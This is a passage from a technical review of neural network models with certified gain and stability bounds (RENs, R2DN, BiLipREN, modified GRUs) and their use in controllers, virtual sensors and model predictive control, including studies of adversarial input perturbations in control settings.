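The second test of the REN used a Wiener-Hammerstein system, a static nonlinearity between two linear systems. The models had to compute an output voltage from two measured input voltages. The training data were two signals of 8,192 samples each, with strong noise entering inside the system. The test signals, a sum of sines and a sine whose frequency slowly changed, had no such noise. All models had about 42,000 parameters.

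Here the RENs typically had about 1 percent of the plain network's sensitivity, a larger difference than on the F-16. They again gave the best combination of low error and low sensitivity. A likely reason is that noise in the training data led the plain network to react to input details that had no real effect on the output. The experiment did not include a noise-free training set, so it doesn't separate this cause from others. Tighter limits raised the error on this system too.

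The patrol-ship study gives a less favourable result for constrained networks. Its constrained network also consists of a linear system in a loop with neurons, and conditions on the weights guarantee a finite incremental gain. It was less accurate than the unconstrained networks on the ordinary test set. On data from outside the training conditions it was about as accurate as they were, whereas for the carts the constraint had improved accuracy on such data.

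The difference in accuracy loss between the two studies may come from the plants or from how the networks were constructed. A ship's heading is the running total of its turning rate, so it doesn't return to its old value after a disturbance, whereas the carts return to rest. The studies also permit different sets of networks, and a smaller set would reduce accuracy more.

### R2DN: the same guarantee at higher speed

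A REN is slow to run because it must solve the equation for $w$ at every time step. Computing the neurons one after another avoids an iterative solver, but graphics processors are fast only when they can do many calculations at once. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) proposed a faster design with the same kind of guarantee.

The robust recurrent deep network (R2DN) sets $D_{11}$ to zero, so there is no equation to solve. To make up for the lost flexibility, it replaces the single layer of neurons with a deep network that never enlarges a difference between two inputs. Methods for building such memoryless networks already existed. The linear system must then have a gain below 1 from $w$ to $v$, so that a difference shrinks each time it travels around the loop. Differences therefore die out, and the whole model is contracting by the small-gain theorem.

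The small-gain condition looks stricter than the one for RENs because it uses only the overall gain of each part. Barbara and colleagues point out that training both parts together makes it less strict, because the parts can learn any change of units on the signals between them that would bring the loop within the condition.

They compared contracting RENs and R2DNs of similar size on a graphics processor. The times are for one time step in the first two tasks and a whole image in the last two.

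| Task | REN | R2DN | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 vibration | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22.4 times |
| Observer for the reaction-diffusion equation | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30.0 times |
| Handwritten digits, read pixel by pixel | 225 ms | 8.25 ms | 27.3 times |
| Small colour photographs, read pixel by pixel | 157 ms | 10.8 ms | 14.5 times |

On a feedback control task, the R2DN was 45.7 times faster than the REN. This advantage also grows as the function to be learned gets harder. When Barbara and colleagues fitted larger and larger networks to one nonlinear function, computing time rose much more steeply with accuracy for RENs than for R2DNs. The gap should be smaller on an ordinary processor, where calculating neuron by neuron is less of a handicap.

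Accuracy was similar overall, with R2DN slightly worse on the F-16 data and the photographs and better as an observer. All these models were contracting, but none had a prescribed gain limit. For models with a limit, the published formulas also require $D_{22}=0$, which removes the direct linear path from input to output. Barbara and colleagues warn that this may reduce flexibility when the limit is tight. It is therefore unknown how much accuracy an R2DN loses at a limit of 10 or 40, and the 2021 F-16 table remains the most detailed measurement in this line of work.

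### BiLipREN under attack

Zhang, Wang and Manchester (2026), in *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN*, returned to a chain of four carts and measured the error under attack directly. Their network has a lower limit $\mu$ as well as an upper limit $\nu$:

$$\mu\|\Delta u\|\le\|\Delta y\|\le\nu\|\Delta u\| .$$

The lower limit makes the network invertible, so one can reconstruct the input from the output. The network is a stack of RENs with rotations between them, and each REN's output changes must point broadly in the same direction as its input changes. Multiplying the layers' limits gives the limits for the whole network.

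The models trained on 200 records of 500 samples each, with forces between −1.5 and 1.5. The attack could change each input sample by up to 0.05. Zhang and colleagues compared the models' outputs under attack with the true output for the unchanged input, so the attack is a corrupted measurement in the sense used here. The errors are relative to the size of the output.

| Network | $\mu$ | $\nu$ | Clean error | Error under attack | Increase |
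|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting REN | none | none | 0.152 | 0.373 | 0.221 |
| BiLipREN | 0.1 | 4 | 0.281 | 0.362 | 0.081 |
| BiLipREN | 0.1 | 8 | 0.216 | 0.321 | 0.105 |
| BiLipREN | 0.1 | 16 | 0.193 | 0.304 | 0.111 |
| BiLipREN | 0.1 | 32 | 0.181 | 0.298 | 0.117 |
| BiLipREN | 0.01 | 8 | 0.179 | 0.287 | 0.108 |
| BiLipREN | 0.05 | 8 | 0.198 | 0.308 | 0.110 |
| BiLipREN | 0.5 | 8 | 0.298 | 0.390 | 0.092 |

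The network with $\nu=4$ was the least affected by the attack, but it still had the highest error under attack of the four networks with $\mu=0.1$ and different upper limits, because its error without an attack was so large. An engineer who wants the lowest total error would choose a looser limit here. A larger attack budget could change the order, since the increase caused by the attack would then be a larger share of the total error.

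Raising the upper limit $\nu$ from 8 to 32 allowed four times the gain, but the increase grew only from 0.105 to 0.117. Either the trained networks were much less sensitive than their limits allowed, or the search missed stronger attacks. The contracting REN was about twice as vulnerable as any BiLipREN in the table. A limit as loose as $\nu=32$ can hardly explain this difference, so it probably comes from the structure of the layers.

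The lower limit also reduced accuracy. The inequality applies to records of any length, including a single sample, so the predicted position must change immediately by at least $\mu$ times any change in force. The last cart in a chain can't do that, because the force first has to set the other three in motion. A larger $\mu$ therefore makes the model less like the plant, and the clean error rises from 0.179 to 0.298 as $\mu$ goes from 0.01 to 0.5. An engineer who needs only simulation, and no inverse, gets no benefit from this loss of accuracy.

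### Does a limit improve generalization or cost accuracy?

Constraining these networks has improved accuracy in some experiments and reduced it in others. Revay and colleagues wrote in 2020 that stability constraints can improve generalization, and the cart experiment supports this claim. In the tutorial, a memoryless network with a prescribed sensitivity limit made fewer errors on unaltered images of handwritten digits than the same kind of network without one. On the F-16 data, however, the error rises steadily as the limit falls, and the BiLipREN results follow the same pattern.

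The two findings fit together if the effect on accuracy depends on which reactions a constraint removes. An unrestricted network can learn reactions that the plant doesn't have, such as those behind a gain of 980. Removing them reduces accuracy only slightly and may improve it on new signals. A limit below the plant's own gain also removes reactions that the plant does have, so the error has to rise. The digit example fits this explanation too, because the correct label of an image doesn't change under a small perturbation, so a classifier needs few strong reactions.

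The evidence that contraction helps plant models generalize comes mainly from one simulated plant. No experiment here shows that lowering the gain limit of an already contracting plant model made it more accurate on new signals. The F-16 experiment could not have shown much about this, because its training and test signals differed mainly in amplitude. A better test would train RENs with several gain limits on the carts at 3 newtons, compare them at 1 and 10 newtons, and compute the plant's gain from its equations.

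An engineer can train the same network with several limits and compare the errors. On the F-16 data, adding a limit of 40 cut the gain found by the search by 60 percent and raised the error by 3.9 percentage points. Lowering the limit to 10 raised the error by another 9.9 points. A limit near 40 is a reasonable choice if nothing else is known, but these errors reflect only the frequencies and amplitudes in the test records. A strong resonance that those records barely excite would hardly affect the comparison, and a model with the chosen limit would underestimate that resonance in service.

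## The learned model inside a controller or a virtual sensor

In simulation, a perturbation of size $d$ moves the output of a model with gain $\gamma$ by at most $\gamma d$. This limit no longer holds once a controller uses the model's output to control the plant. The plant's response changes the model's next inputs, so part of the perturbation's effect feeds back into the model.

Suppose a virtual sensor estimates a tank's level from the measured inflow and other signals, and a controller adjusts the inflow to keep the estimate at 100 centimetres. If the flow meter drifts and the estimate becomes 5 centimetres too high, the controller reduces the inflow. This lowers both the level and the flow meter's reading, so the estimate changes again. If the estimate stays 5 centimetres too high, the loop settles with the true level at 95 centimetres and the estimate on the operator's display at 100.

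### The small-gain condition

The effect is easiest to follow in internal model control, which feeds back only the model's error. The controller sends its input $u$ to both the plant and the learned model. It subtracts the difference between their outputs, $e=P(u)-S(u)$, from the target and computes the next input from the result. With a perfect model and no disturbance, $e$ is zero and there is no feedback, so the whole system is stable if the controller and the plant are both stable.

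With an imperfect model, two gains matter. The controller's gain $\gamma_c$ is the largest ratio of a change in $u$ to the change in $e$ that caused it. The model-error gain $\gamma_e$ is the largest ratio of a change in $e$ to the change in $u$ that caused it. Suppose $\gamma_e=1.5$ and $\gamma_c=0.5$, and a disturbance changes $e$ by 1. The controller then changes $u$ by at most 0.5, which changes $e$ by at most another 0.75. The next trip round the loop adds at most 0.56, the one after that 0.42, and so on. The total change in $e$ is at most $1/(1-0.75)=4$. In general, a disturbance of size $d$ changes $e$ by at most

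$$\frac{d}{1-\gamma_e\gamma_c}\qquad\text{if}\quad\gamma_e\gamma_c<1.$$

The requirement that the product be below 1 is the small-gain condition, and it guarantees stability.

If the model-error gain is 3, the product is 1.5 and the condition doesn't guarantee stability. The loop may still be stable, because gains don't capture the sign and timing of the returning signal. For example, let the model error follow $e(t+1)=0.9e(t)+0.3u(t)$, which has a gain of 3, and let the controller compute $u=0.5(r-e)$ from the target $r$. Substituting gives $e(t+1)=0.75e(t)+0.15r$, so disturbances die out. If the model overestimates the plant's response instead of underestimating it, the 0.3 becomes −0.3. The coefficient of $e(t)$ is then 1.05, so disturbances grow by 5 percent per step, although the product of the gains is still 1.5.

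The model-error gain can be large even when the model's gain has a certified bound. If the plant's gain is $G$ and the model's is $\gamma$, the model-error gain $\gamma_e$ is only guaranteed to satisfy $\gamma_e\le G+\gamma$. For example, a model that always outputs zero has a gain of 0 but a model-error gain of $G$.

The small-gain condition can also be too strict. The model $y=u+0.01\sin(1000u)$ of the plant $y=u$ has a model-error gain of 10, although its error never exceeds 0.01. It is better to treat this error as a bounded disturbance. A controller with a peak gain of 0.5 then changes $u$ by at most 0.005 because of the error. Schoellig and colleagues give two ways to include model error in a stability analysis, as a bounded disturbance or with a probabilistic description.

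### Internal model control with GRUs

Bonassi and Scattolini (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Network-based Internal Model Control design for stable nonlinear systems*, built an internal model controller from two GRU networks. The first learns a model of the plant. The second learns an approximate inverse of that model, computing the input that makes the model produce a desired output. The inverse is approximate because an exact one may be unstable or may not exist. Bonassi and Scattolini trained both networks to meet the δISS condition for GRUs and assumed that the plant's output stays bounded when its input does.

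In tests on a benchmark system of four tanks, the scheme performed better than internal model control with feedforward networks and about as well as MPC, with far less computation during operation. The controller only has to run two networks forward at each step, so it can work on a small embedded processor.

A low model gain is less attractive when the controller uses the model's inverse. If the model responds to some input changes with a gain of only 0.1, its inverse amplifies the corresponding output changes tenfold. A gain limit below the plant's own gain can therefore make the controller aggressive as well as making the model insensitive. For a BiLipREN, the lower limit $\mu$ prevents this by keeping the gain of the inverse at or below $1/\mu$.

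### The optimizer finds the model's errors

In MPC, the optimizer itself can find an input on which the model is wrong, even without an attacker. Suppose it compares 1,000 input signals that would each have a cost of 10 on the real plant, and the model's cost predictions have independent random errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The optimizer chooses the signal with the lowest predicted cost, which is typically about 6.8, although the actual cost is 10.

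An optimizer that follows the model's derivatives can do this with far fewer trials, much like the gradient search for adversarial examples. However, the attack searches for any large error, whereas the optimizer searches for a low predicted cost, so it favors only errors that make that cost too low. The optimizer also has more freedom, because its inputs must stay within the actuator's limits but not within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of a normal signal.

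One remedy is to penalize inputs that are far from the recorded ones. If the model's error at a recorded input $u$ is $e(u)$, its error at an input a distance $d$ away is at most

$$e(u)+(G+\gamma)\,d .$$

For the chain of carts, suppose that both gains are 0.5 metres per newton and the error on the record is 0.5 metres. The error is at most 2.5 metres for a force signal 2 newtons away, but this limit rises to 20.5 metres at a distance of 20 newtons. A low model gain reduces the limit, but the plant's gain remains in the formula whatever the designer does.

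Model predictive control (MPC) corrects part of the resulting error by replanning at every step from new measurements. But if the model makes the same mistake every time, each new plan contains it too.

### Why the proofs use δISS

Each new plan needs a starting value for the model's hidden state. If the model is δISS, the controller can run a copy of it on the plant's inputs and use the copy's state once the effect of its wrong initial value has faded. An observer can provide a starting value sooner. Bonassi and colleagues describe a type of network that needs no observer, because its state is a list of recent inputs and measured outputs.

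A typical stability proof for MPC shows that the cost of the remaining plan falls at every step. After the controller applies the first input, the rest of the plan is still available and has a lower cost than the whole plan did. This argument works only if the plant ends up where the plan predicted, and a small error in the state estimate puts it somewhere else. δISS limits the distance between the predicted and actual trajectories, so the designer can reserve a fixed margin for it, which may not be enough without δISS.

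The proof concerns the model. It applies to the plant only if the margin is large enough to cover the model's error as well.

### What restarting the hidden state does

Because MPC restarts its predictions at every control step, model errors have little time to accumulate. Twenty steps after a lasting input change of 1, the output of the linear plant with coefficient 0.99 has moved by 0.18. The two faulty models, with coefficients 0.999 and 1.001, both predict 0.20. With a horizon of 20 steps and a correct starting state, even the unstable model is nearly harmless.

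Restarting also makes the predictions depend more on the measurements. If the controller starts each prediction from an output reading that is 0.1 too high, 82 percent of that error remains at the end of the plant's 20-step prediction, and the next restart brings back the full error.

Some software causes a different problem by processing data in blocks and resetting the hidden state to zero, rather than to an estimate, before each one. If it resets every 100 steps, the output of even a perfect model of the 0.99 plant under a constant input of 1 rises to 0.63, drops to zero and starts again, so it never reaches the plant's output of 1. A model of a slow plant therefore needs blocks much longer than the plant's memory, or a hidden state that carries over from one block to the next.

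### Guarantees within a region

Requiring the model to be globally δISS rules out plants that are unstable or have several rest points. In *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties*, Ravasio, La Bella and colleagues (2025) require δISS only of the controlled system, and if necessary only in a limited region. They point out that physical systems operate in bounded regions anyway because their actuators have limits.

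A small example shows how this works. The system

$$x(t+1)=1.2\,x(t)+\tanh(u(t))$$

is unstable without control. With the feedback $u=-1.4x$, each step multiplies a small difference between two runs by $1.2-1.4s$, where $s$ is the slope of tanh. If $s$ can be anything from 0 to 1, this factor can reach 1.2, so a global proof fails. It has to fail, because tanh never exceeds 1 and no input can bring back a state above 5. But as long as $u$ stays within ±0.88, the slope is at least 0.5 and the factor lies between −0.2 and 0.5. For states within ±0.63, every step therefore at least halves the difference between two runs.

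Ravasio and colleagues give each neuron a number $h\ge1$ that describes this trade-off. With $h=1$, the slope may be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the guarantee is global. With a larger $h$, the slope must be at least $1-1/h$, which is true only near zero. In the example, $h=2$ gives the range of ±0.88. Raising $h$ makes the matrix inequalities for the controller easier to satisfy but shrinks the region where the guarantee holds. They design an observer in the same way. Its main inequality can be satisfied for some $h$ exactly when the measurements reveal every part of the linearized model's state that doesn't fade on its own.

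A region of ±0.63 is small compared with the range of ±5 from which recovery is possible. Ravasio and colleagues enlarge this region with tube-based MPC. The controller plans a trajectory as if there were no disturbances, and the simple feedback keeps the real state inside a tube around this plan. In the example, disturbances of up to 0.1 per step give a tube of half-width $0.1/(1-0.5)=0.2$. The feedback then needs at most 0.28 of the permitted input range, which leaves ±0.60 for the plan. With a long enough horizon, the controller can recover from states of up to about 2.7.

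The design was tested in simulation on a process that neutralizes acid. The theory assumes that the plant obeys the network's equations exactly, apart from disturbances and measurement noise of known maximum size. For a learned model, this maximum has to include the model's error, and the method does not show how to find it.

### A virtual sensor in the feedback path

A virtual sensor can destabilize a loop that was stable with a real one, because its estimate has its own delay and errors. Hilgert and Schwung (2025), in *Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems*, analyse a loop made up of a known linear plant, a proportional-integral (PI) controller with limits on its output, and a gated recurrent network that estimates one of the plant's outputs. They want to prove that the whole loop returns to its rest point from every starting state, which is called global asymptotic stability.

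Their proof uses a Lyapunov function, a function of the state that is positive away from the rest point and falls at every step. The Lur'e-Postnikov type adds the integral of each neuron's activation to a quadratic function of the state. These integrals add information about the shape of tanh to the proof, but they cause a problem for GRUs and LSTMs, whose gates multiply one signal by another. The integral of such a product generally depends on the path between two points, so it doesn't define a function of the state. This rules out a Lur'e-Postnikov proof for standard GRUs, but the norm-based δISS conditions still apply to them.

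Hilgert and Schwung therefore changed the network:

$$r=\sigma(W_ru+U_rh+b_r),\qquad \tilde h=\tanh(Wu+Uh+Mr+b),\qquad h^+=(1-\sigma(\alpha))\circ\tilde h+\sigma(\alpha)\circ h .$$

The gate $r$ now adds to the other signals inside tanh instead of multiplying the old state. After training, the vector $\alpha$ fixes the proportions of old and new content. The network therefore can't adjust how long it keeps information based on the input, which is much of what gates are for. In return, it consists of a linear system in a loop with neurons, like the networks with a fixed sensitivity limit, so one could also bound its gain with the matrix inequality for those networks.

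To see whether this reduces accuracy, they predicted the remaining life of simulated jet engines. The root mean square error, averaged over many training runs with different settings, was 20.65 for the new network, 19.41 for a GRU, 21.24 for an LSTM and 23.87 for a feedforward network. The spread between runs was about 2.5 for both the new network and the GRU, so the difference between their averages is small by comparison. This test gives little evidence about tasks in which the network has to hold information for varying lengths of time.

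The stability test used a linearized boiler and, as the virtual sensor, a network with only three hidden neurons. The solver reported that the stability condition was satisfied, and in simulation the loop behaved much as it did with the real measurement. The printed matrices give reason to doubt the proof, however. The condition has to cover every nonlinearity with a slope between 0 and 1, including one whose output is always zero. If the output of the controller's limiter were always zero, no command would reach the boiler. Both the boiler and the controller contain integrators, so a difference in their states would then last forever. The condition is a strict inequality that rules this out, so it can't have an exact solution. The solver worked with a tolerance of 0.00001, which may explain why it reported one.

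Hilgert and Schwung argue that their method is less conservative than norm-based conditions, but they did not compare the two on the same loop. The argument is plausible because norms discard signs, and signs determined stability in the example with a gain product of 1.5. A norm-based condition shows that an ordinary GRU is stable by itself, for any plant, but the engineer still has to analyse the loop. The Lur'e-Postnikov condition covers the whole loop, but only for the modified network and a known linear plant. It gives no bound on how far a corrupted measurement can move the plant, because global asymptotic stability concerns only the return to rest.

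### The gain of a whole loop

*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) gives a certified bound on the incremental gain from a disturbance to the output of a loop that contains a linear plant, a feedforward network and a block of bounded uncertainty. A single semidefinite program with an inequality for every neuron can compute such a bound, but the program soon becomes too large to solve. The small-gain test takes much less computation because it replaces the network with one number, but it loses the information about how the network and the plant interact.

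The method splits the large problem into one part for the plant and one for the network. Three matrices link the parts and describe how the network responds in different directions. If these matrices contain only the network's overall gain, the method reduces to the small-gain test. Otherwise, the computer improves the matrices in turn. The size of the final problem depends on the width of the network's last two layers, not on the network's depth.

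The table gives the lowest bound that each approach reached. The networks in the first four rows have 50 neurons per layer.

| Loop | Full program | New method | Small gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-state plant, 20 layers | 6.48 | 6.51 | 7.40 |
| One-state plant, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 6.92 | 7.61 |
| Five-state plant, 20 layers | 7.76 | 7.91 | 9.82 |
| Five-state plant, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |
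| Spacecraft docking | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.79 |

In the docking example, a linear controller and a small network steer one spacecraft towards another, and the thrusters may be up to 5 percent stronger or weaker than commanded. The gain measures changes in position and velocity relative to disturbances in thrust. The new method's bound on this gain is 7 percent above the full program's, and the small-gain bound is 56 percent above it.

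All computations ran on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. The full program ran out of memory at 80 layers. At 5,000 layers, one of the more accurate ways to bound the network's gain took over an hour and another ran out of memory, so the new method had to use a rougher way of bounding it. Its computing times were otherwise similar to those of the small-gain test. These times cover one check of a given bound and exclude the repeated checks needed to find the lowest bound.

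Wang and colleagues did not search for the worst disturbance, so we don't know how close even the full program's bounds are to the true gains. They also show that, although any two runs of a certified loop approach each other, both may keep moving if the uncertain part changes over time.

The method should extend to some recurrent networks, such as the R2DN, because we can count their linear system as part of the plant. It doesn't fit GRUs and LSTMs, because their gates multiply signals together. If the network is a model of the plant, its error has to go into the uncertainty block, which again requires a bound on that error.

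### Small changes in a forecast

A controller may also depend on a forecast of something outside the plant, such as electricity demand. Li, Topcu and Chinchali (2022), in *Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control*, studied a simulated battery that follows

$$x(t+1)=x(t)-u(t)+S(t).$$

Here $x$ is the charge relative to half full, $u$ is the operator's action and $S$ is the demand. The controller has an exact model of these dynamics and chooses actions that minimize the sum of all $x^2$ and $u^2$, but it receives a falsified forecast of $S$.

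For a linear plant without limits on the actions, the extra cost is a quadratic function of the forecast error. The worst error of a given size is therefore an eigenvector of a known matrix. This matrix depends on the dynamics and the cost weights but not on the actual demand, so an attacker can compute the worst error in advance. On 120 hours of real demand data from the eastern United States, forecast errors with root sums of squares of 2, 7 and 20 raised the cost by 85, 1,000 and 8,500 percent on average. Random errors of the same sizes raised it much less.

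Other attacks targeted the limits on the actions. At the largest error size, they raised the biggest single action by 53 percent, up to its permitted maximum, and the total of all actions by 12 percent. Li and colleagues warn that an attack could leave the controller with no permitted solution, but in their experiments the actions reached the limit without exceeding it.

The large cost increases depend on the controller planning all 120 actions at once from the starting charge and never correcting them, as it does in the formulas. Every forecast error then accumulates in the battery's charge. A forecast that is too high by the same amount every hour leaves the charge wrong by more than 100 times that amount. If the controller measured the charge and replanned every hour, the error in the charge would settle at about 1.6 times the hourly forecast error. The 8,500 percent increase therefore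 applies to a plan carried out without feedback, and ordinary MPC would greatly reduce it.

### What a gain bound does not cover

A bound on the model's gain does not limit the difference between the model and the real plant. Estimating that difference requires plant measurements, which describe only the conditions under which they were taken.

Faults in the plant are outside the bound as well. If a pipe starts to leak, the model still computes the same level from the same inflow, so its estimate is wrong even though its gain hasn't changed. The bound does apply to a failed sensor, because the failure changes the model's input, but the change may be too large for the bound to be useful. With a gain of 20 centimetres per litre per second, a flow meter that sticks at zero when the flow is 3 litres per second can move the estimated level by 60 centimetres. A separate fault detector or a second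 sensor has to handle such faults.

Operation outside the recorded data is a particular problem in a control loop, because the signals the controller sends to the plant depend on the model. A new controller sends different signals from those in the original experiments, even if the targets stay the same. A low test error on the old records is then weak evidence that the model is accurate under the new controller, and the error limit $e(u)+(G+\gamma)d$ grows with the distance from those records. Engineers can reduce this problem by running the controller within cautious limits, collecting new data, and checking the model again.

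None of the studies described here documents harm to an operating plant from an adversarial input to a learned model. Their attacks used recorded data or simulations. The studies tested methods and didn't investigate accidents, so they can't rule out that such harm has occurred. A real case could also be hard to recognize, because the plant's log would contain a slightly wrong measurement followed by a normal reaction of the controller, much like the log of an ordinary sensor fault.
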